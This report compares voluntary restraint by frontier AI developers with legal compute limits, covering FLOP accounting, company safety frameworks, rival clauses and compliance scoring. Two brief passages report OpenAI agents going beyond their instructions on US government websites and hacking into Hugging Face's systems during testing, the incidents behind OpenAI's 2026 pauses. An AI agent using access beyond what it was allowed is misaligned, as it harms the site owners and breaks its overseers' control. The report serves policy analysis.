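# Voluntary restraint by AI developers compared with mandatory compute limits

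## What self-imposed limits and compute limits are

Voluntary restraint is a limit on training, internal use or release that a company building advanced AI models sets for itself without a legal duty. Companies sometimes stop a training run, keep a finished model inside the company, or promise to go no further until they have better safeguards. Governments can also set limits by law, for example by regulating compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Both approaches are aimed mainly at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level yet reached.

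There were several cases of restraint in 2026. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted training of its newest models twice within three months. The second halt came in late September, after the company disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The same week, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

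### Training, internal use and release

A limit can apply to a model's training, internal use, or release. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it performs well on large amounts of text and other data. A later phase of training, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Internal use begins when the company's own staff start using the model, for instance to write code. Release is when people outside the company get access.

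Internal use is the easiest of these to overlook. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Staff often use versions that lack the safeguards customers see, and a company can let such a system read its private code or launch training runs. Outsiders don't learn of this unless the company chooses to disclose it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) assumes that companies will use the most advanced future systems internally first, so a limit that covers only release would come too late to prevent some of the risk.

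OpenAI has set a limit at this middle point. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access.

There is also a case for applying rules to training itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules on the use of finished models cannot by themselves prevent the worst harms. A copy of a model runs on fairly little hardware, so nobody can reliably find every copy, and thieves may take a model that its developer never released. Some harms can also spread far beyond the computer running the model, for example if the model designs a dangerous pathogen.

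### How to count training compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the compute used on a model to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse, but a limit in FLOP restricts how much calculation goes into a model, while a limit in FLOP/s restricts how much hardware can work on it at once.

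The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model learns from. The 6 has a simple origin, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out in a study for the European Commission's research service. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, or 2N. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice that, or 4N. The sum is 6N for each token, and there are D tokens.

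Training a model with 10^12 (one trillion) parameters on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (1.67 × 10^13), or about 10^26, FLOP.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they achieve. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10^15 FLOP/s and the share achieved in training at 20% to 60%. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 such chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

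Both methods are approximations. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the active ones, and the formula leaves out the extra computation that very long training texts require. The errors tend to be small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. That hardly matters for rules that set thresholds at powers of ten, though it could matter to a developer just below a threshold.

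### Kinds of voluntary restraint

The simplest kind is a **pause**, which stops work under way or planned. Pauses are often partial. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout. The phrase "paused training" in a headline can therefore mean that a company stopped all of its training or only some of it.

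In a **delayed or restricted release**, the developer holds a model back for a time, or releases it to fewer people or with fewer abilities than it could. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's slowdown of its then-unreleased Astra model may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

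In an **if-then commitment**, a developer writes down in advance that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will add particular safeguards or stop. Developers usually put these commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its top level for hacking ability is "Critical." OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August slowdown to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach that level and to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during testing, hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If-then commitments and pauses therefore overlap in practice, since a written commitment was part of the reason for this pause.

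In a **joint pledge**, several developers make the same promises together, usually with a government as host. Seven companies made one at the Biden White House in July 2023. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies promised to test their models for dangers but didn't explain how the results would affect decisions to release them. Six companies signed a second pledge with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027,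 according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

None of those four layers limits how much or how fast a company trains. Companies that sign the accord promise only to check for faults, though this could still lead to restraint if an auditor finds one and the board stops work because of it.

### Kinds of compute rule

Most compute numbers in law are **thresholds**, amounts of compute above which legal duties apply. A developer may exceed a threshold as long as it carries out those duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as one that may pose "systemic risk" unless shown otherwise. Its developer must then notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Act also lets the Commission demand fixes or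 a recall from the market. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained a similar reporting threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using any such threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

A compute **cap** is an amount or rate of compute that a developer may not exceed, whereas a threshold is a level at which reporting starts. A limit's name may not show which kind it is; the difference is what a developer may lawfully do after passing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training above a "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, which is therefore a cap. Its lower "Monitored Threshold" is a threshold in the ordinary sense.

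*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of compute cap. A FLOP cap limits the total operations a developer may perform over some period, while a hardware cap limits the computing capacity it may use.

As of December 5, 2026, no country is known to have a domestic cap on training compute in force, though caps have been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, which include measures such as advance approval of training runs and ceilings on chip production. The frontier AI laws that California and New York passed in 2025 rely on disclosure, such as quarterly summaries of internal use and prompt reports of incidents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a duty to notify could gradually become a duty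 to get permission. A regulator that could refuse a training run would have something close to a cap, applied case by case.

A compute **allocation rule** sets what share of a developer's compute may go to each purpose. For example, a law might let a company use no more than a third of its chips to build new models and reserve the rest for serving customers or safety research. Such a rule doesn't limit total compute, so a company that doubles its chips may also double its training, which a fixed cap would prevent. Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" more broadly, for any way governments steer compute toward some actors or projects and away from others.

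**Controls on chip supply** limit who can get the hardware. Under a new rule the United States issued in November 2026, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). The rule is mandatory and may well slow some foreign developers, but it doesn't limit how much compute American companies can use to train models in the United States.

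### Why regulators look to compute, and why lone restraint is costly

Compute appeals to regulators because they can control it before any harm occurs. A developer can estimate C from its plans, so a rule can apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Belfield expected regulation of frontier training to concern only five to ten of the largest companies in the world, each with one or two such runs a year. Chips are also physical objects that a government can count, track and withhold, which is hard to do with data or algorithms. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59.

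The case has two weaknesses. First, tracking is far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so a government could do better. Second, compute is an imperfect measure of ability, because better algorithms yield the same ability from less compute. Erben and colleagues add that the link between a model's initial training and its ability has weakened, since developers now gain much from letting models calculate longer before they answer. They still rate compute the best measure available before release. Overall, compute seems a more reliable guide to who is building at the frontier than to how dangerous a given model is.

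A company that restrains itself bears the burden alone, while the added safety benefits everyone, including competitors who keep going. According to Fortune, OpenAI wrote that it had "incurred great cost" from its August measures. The new monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing bill for the activity it covers, on top of delays to research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* compared the slowdown with a speed-up at a rival. In an essay that OpenAI published in September, the author repeated the company's readiness to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and called for broader intervention. OpenAI did slow down, so a company can evidently bear the burden for a while, but it is much less clear how long it would do so with a rival catching up.

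### Displacement and reinforcement

A binding government rule may change how much developers voluntarily restrain themselves. **Displacement** happens when the rule causes developers to restrain themselves less than they would have without it. **Reinforcement** happens when the rule causes them to restrain themselves more than it requires.

Suppose a developer would test each new model for eight weeks before release if there were no law, and a new law requires five. If the developer cuts its testing to six weeks, that is displacement, even though six is still more than the law requires. If it stays at eight, that is not reinforcement, because the law has changed nothing. If it increases testing to nine weeks because of the law, that is reinforcement. A different developer that would have tested for three weeks and now tests for exactly five is only complying.

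Detecting displacement requires comparing a developer's restraint under the rule with what the same developer would have done in the same period without it. Detecting reinforcement requires the same comparison, plus one between the developer's restraint and the rule's requirements. Since no one can observe what would have happened without the rule, the closest substitutes are similar developers the rule does not cover, or the same developer before and after the rule, allowing for everything else that changed. The comparison also has to cover training, internal use and release separately, because a company could test longer before release while becoming less strict about what its own staff run.

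A before-and-after comparison can mislead. The European Commission's power to fine developers of the largest models was due to begin on August 2, 2026. Later that month, OpenAI announced its slowdown, citing the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. Someone who looked only at the dates might credit the law instead.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to compare a product's safety under various rules with its safety under none. In the model, one company builds a general AI system and a second adapts it for a particular use. When a weak safety standard applies only to the second company, the product can end up less safe than with no standard, because the first company can cut its own spending on safety and leave the second to meet the legal minimum. Suitable standards on both companies can raise safety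 above the unregulated level, since each is then committed to doing its part. However, the model covers a supplier and its customer deciding how much to invest in safety, so its results may not apply to rival frontier developers facing a limit on training.

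## How to read a company's self-imposed limit

To judge whether a law changed a company's behavior, you first need to know what the company had promised. Most of these promises are in safety frameworks, and a framework may run to twenty pages with only a few sentences that limit anything. Six questions help to find those sentences:

1. What triggers the limit? It could be a level of model ability, an amount of compute, a date or an incident.
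2. Who measures whether the company has reached the trigger?
3. What must then happen? The company may have to stop, add safeguards or only write a report.
4. Does the limit cover training and internal use, or only release?
5. Who can change it, and how fast?
6. What excuses the company from it?

It also helps to check the verbs, because "we will" is a promise, while "we aim to" and "we may" are not. The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

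| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, to sabotage important work, or to automate research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and AI research |
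| Who measures | Company staff; the chief executive and a safety officer approve; outsiders review some reports | Company staff; an internal advisory group reviews; the chief executive or a delegate decides | Company staff, with outsiders where the company finds it appropriate or a rule requires it |
| What must happen | The company carries out listed plans and reports on the risks; it must delay only in certain competitive situations | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The company applies safeguards that it planned in advance |
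| Coverage | Reports cover released models and the riskiest internal ones; a delay would cover development and release | Release at High; development as well at Critical | Testing throughout a model's life; safeguards for release and some large-scale internal use |
| Who can change it | The board, after consulting an outside trust; a change can take effect on the day of publication | Company leadership, on the advisory group's advice; the board can reverse it | The company; it has published four versions in 23 months |
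| Excuses | No duty to delay if a close rival lacks strong safeguards | A rival's release without comparable safeguards, under conditions | The 2025 text made adoption partly dependent on other developers |

Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents to satisfy new laws, so it is worth checking which document a quotation comes from.

### Triggers, and the early use of compute

A framework applies only to the dangers it lists. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets several criteria, including that staff can measure it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this leaves out dangers nobody has yet named or learned to measure. Companies can also shorten the list. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).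 Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list.

The first frameworks also used compute as a trigger, but for new tests rather than a stop. The companies measured effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by any gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses twice as many FLOP and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold.

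Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold safety buffer. Staff had to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. The buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that a model that had just passed could grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 away (6 ÷ 4).

This proved hard. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its methods could not give confident predictions. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates. The current policy has no compute trigger for tests. Instead, Anthropic promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders can check whether a report is on time more easily than they can check effective compute. But much can change in six months, so Anthropic also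 promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable".

### Who measures, and what follows

Anthropic's threshold for automated research led to a dispute over measurement in 2026. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress has doubled or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

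Because progress compounds, doubling its pace means two years of growth in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled pace. To reach Anthropic's threshold, the pace must be double both what the company would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI helped much. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, and that AI has kept it at ninefold, the same as in the best earlier years. That is double the first pace (3 × 3 = 9) but not the second, so Anthropic has not reached its threshold. The company settled this point in its July 2026 revision, reasoning that such a trend might continue without accelerating.

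The nonprofit evaluator METR then looked at Anthropic's unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the company's private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, compared with the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward saying that Anthropic had not crossed it.

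On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both can be true, since one judgment is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. However, Anthropic did not let METR publish some of the forecasts, so outsiders can't check that judgment.

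Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for threats, to fund ambitious security research, and to become better at breaking its own safeguards than its bug-bounty participants. It must also publish reports on this work, with outside review. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, such as security that would probably withstand even well-resourced attackers, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

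On paper, OpenAI has the strictest consequence of the three, since a Critical model halts development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI does not state how sure it has to be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment." Google DeepMind has a similar weakness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the company's higher security standard but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

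A company's commitments about internal use need separate attention. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analyzed. Because the 30 days begin with the company's own determination, staff could be using such a model for a month or more before the public learns about the risk. The promise only requires Anthropic to publish an analysis, so the company can keep it without restricting what staff do with the model.

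### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic said the policy implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, summarizes this as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

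The next three versions kept that promise but loosened some of the details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from danger. It also extended one testing interval from three months to six, after the company had finished a round of tests three days late. In March 2025 Anthropic gave up a commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. Two months later it narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

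Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moved the stricter safeguards into the second group. The new version also added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments." Later revisions in 2026 tightened some procedures. An April revision, for example, gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

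Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot make AI safe alone. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. A second reason was that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need.

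Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that many people had relied on the old policy for important decisions, and calls the new one "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt the company. Zvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of costly choices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but writes that "we would stop" if the company came to believe it could not build AI safely.

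Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would do little good, and its critics can still be right that it had promised one. The critics' point matters more to someone deciding how far to rely on voluntary restraint. Amodei's statement also leaves the decision to stop with the company and includes no trigger that an outsider could check.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with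 such models can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic will delay as needed until it at least matches them.

This leaves out the case in which a close competitor is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. Critics worry about this case most because competitive pressure is strongest then. Both promises also require evidence about rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic admits it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgment.

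If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to the risks others already create, its board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The company must also describe how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the excuse more visible but don't prevent Anthropic from using it.

OpenAI's clause differs in that it lets the company lower safeguards it already requires. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that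 once a dangerous ability is widely available, withholding it from OpenAI's own users prevents less harm. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) attributes the clause to growing pressure to release models quickly.

The last condition gives some protection against a race to the bottom. If two companies each had to stay more protective than the other, they could not keep undercutting each other, at least if they agreed on how to compare safeguards. It gives much less protection against a rival with no framework at all, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above that rival's level. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version was vaguer than either. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar protocols, but it gave no test for deciding.

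Rival clauses, which let a company relax its limits because of what other developers do, are older than these texts. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Commenters on the post answered that the old policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into it. The early exceptions were fairly narrow. In 2023 Anthropic had in mind an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The 2024 version widened this to any frontier developer that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky is right that an exception existed, but a reader of the first version would not have expected ordinary competition to trigger it.

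### What sixteen companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies also promised to write frameworks when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China.

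Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If no safeguards could do that, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They agreed to publish frameworks on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to be open about how they carried them out, with exceptions for sensitive information.

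The Seoul text covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a rival's conduct. Its weak point is that each company sets the thresholds that trigger it and judges whether it has reached them. The companies also created no body to enforce it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with published policies. Whether those companies followed their policies has to be judged from compliance scores.

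Anthropic's 2026 revision is hard to reconcile with its 2024 promise at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. The company now writes that it can't commit on its own to the strictest safeguards it recommends. It could reconcile the two by defining an intolerable risk as one that its models add to the risks from other companies. The Seoul text allows this reading because it doesn't define "intolerable."

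### Are revisable commitments limits at all?

Karnofsky has made the fullest case for commitments that companies expect to revise. In a 2024 essay on if-then commitments, he argued that AI may advance too quickly for companies to wait until researchers know which thresholds and tests are right. He therefore wanted companies to publish rough versions early, try them out and correct them, which they can do faster than legislators can amend a law. Regulators could later build on what worked. GovAI offers some support for this last step, noting that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

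Anthropic set a precise number for its compute buffer, found that it could not make the measurements needed to apply it, and admitted this publicly. If a law had required a sixfold buffer, developers might have spent years producing estimates that nobody trusted.

One objection to self-imposed limits is that a company has not limited itself if it can revise the limit whenever it likes. Zvi makes this point about Anthropic's current policy, arguing that readers ultimately have to trust the company because it can change the policy at any time. The board must approve a revision, but Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object beforehand.

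Karnofsky's argument justifies revisions that correct a mistake, such as a test that does not work. It is a weaker justification for dropping a limit because it has become burdensome. One way to tell these apart is to check how close the company was to the limit when it made the change. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automating research. Version 3.0 came out two weeks later. The company must have been working on such a large rewrite for longer than that, so the dates don't prove that one caused the other. But Anthropic did withdraw its unconditional promise at about the time when the promise might have started to restrict it.

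A revisable commitment can still have some force, because a company that weakens one has to do so in public and answer its critics. OpenAI's leadership could have rewritten its framework in August 2026, when Astra approached the Critical level, but slowed down instead.

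## How to check whether a company kept its commitments

Most company promises are too broad to check as written. For example, two honest observers might disagree about whether a company has done enough to keep a promise to protect its models from theft. To score a promise, you divide it into separate actions, decide in advance what evidence would show that a company took each one, and look for that evidence in the same kinds of places for every company. It also helps to have two people score independently, since their disagreements often show where the promise is vague.

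### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did this for the promises that companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- to attack their own models in search of dangers, known as red-teaming
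- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect model weights
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to mark AI-generated audio and images
- to publish reports on their models
- to research risks to society
- to use AI on large social problems

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording and scored 16 companies on each, which made 480 scores. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and policies, and ignored leaks and news stories. A company got a 1 if this evidence met the criterion and a 0 if it didn't or if the researchers found none. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

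### An example: protecting model weights

A model's weights are essentially its parameters, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The White House text asks for three things, which became three indicators. This is how two of the companies did:

| Part of the promise | What counts as evidence | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store weights in a secure environment | Security controls specific to weights; general cloud security is not enough | Yes: research environments that protect weights | Yes: for example, controls that require two people |
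| Run a program to detect insider threats | A program that covers the company's models or AI services | No evidence found | Yes: its safety framework indicates one |
| Limit access to staff who need it | Access rules specific to weights, not only to data or code | Yes: an internal service that manages access | No: it describes access tools, but not specifically for weights |
| Score | | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

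Microsoft also scored two out of three, Amazon and Google scored one each, and ten companies scored zero. Palantir got all three points by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference seems to come from Palantir's three points, since the companies earned 11 of 48 possible points with them (23%) and 8 of 48 without them (17%). Either average is the lowest of the eight commitments.

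A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Meta had also already released the weights of its flagship model for anyone to download, though the promise still covered its unreleased models. A pass can be weak evidence too. The evidence for Anthropic's insider program was a statement in Anthropic's own safety framework, so the researchers were partly using one company promise to check another.

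### The overall scores

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or 4 of 30 points.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. The signing date itself probably matters little. Six of the seven early signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Forum membership itself earned companies up to two of the 30 available points, which accounts for at most 7 percentage points of the 34-percentage-point gap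 between members and everyone else.

Small differences between companies' scores don't mean much, because they depend on the scoring method. Eight companies made no models that generate audio or images, so they got full marks for watermarking. Palantir got 7 of its 14 points from commitments that did not apply to it. Removing these default points for all companies lowers the average to about 50%. Commitments with more indicators also count more toward the score, so public reporting, with seven, counts more than twice as much as the security of model weights, with three. If each commitment counts equally, the average is 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google. Large differences, such as the gap between Apple and OpenAI, would remain under any reasonable scoring method.

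### The Seoul deadline

The promise that companies made at Seoul, to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, is easier to score because it has a date and a product. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks who has published one. An early version of the list still includes OpenAI's original framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025, so it shows the position at most about two months after the deadline. By then 11 of 20 signatories had published a framework. (Four companies had joined the original sixteen.)

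At most ten of the original sixteen companies met the deadline. Ten had published, but xAI's text was only a draft. Of the other six, IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing.

Companies do worse when judged on whether they did everything they promised. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, applied this stricter check and found that most had fallen short. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), these included Meta and xAI, although both had published something.

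By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, the new one being Nvidia. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026. The deadline seems to have had some effect, since several companies published theirs in the days around the summit. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before they promised to, and the remaining companies had little reason to hurry after the deadline passed.

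### Late and missing safety reports

Another simple check is to compare the date a company released a model with the date it published the model's safety report. The White House signatories promised public reports on their models. ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the Seoul companies also promised to report on capabilities and limitations.

Several companies have fallen short of this, at least on a plain reading:

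- Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI may have a point, because the White House promises covered only some models. The July 2023 text covered models more powerful than any then released. The September text changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company can therefore release a weaker model without a report and still keep its word, and the company usually decides which of its models is weaker. Google's position is harder to defend, because people could already use the model, whatever Google called it, so any risks the report was supposed to describe had already begun.

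A report can also arrive in time for a model's release but after the company has begun using the model internally. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its flagship model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use," according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### A regular scorecard: the AI Safety Index

The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and it publishes the index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The indicators within an area had no fixed weights, so each expert decided which mattered most. The overall score is the average across areas, on a scale where an A is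 4.0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
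| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

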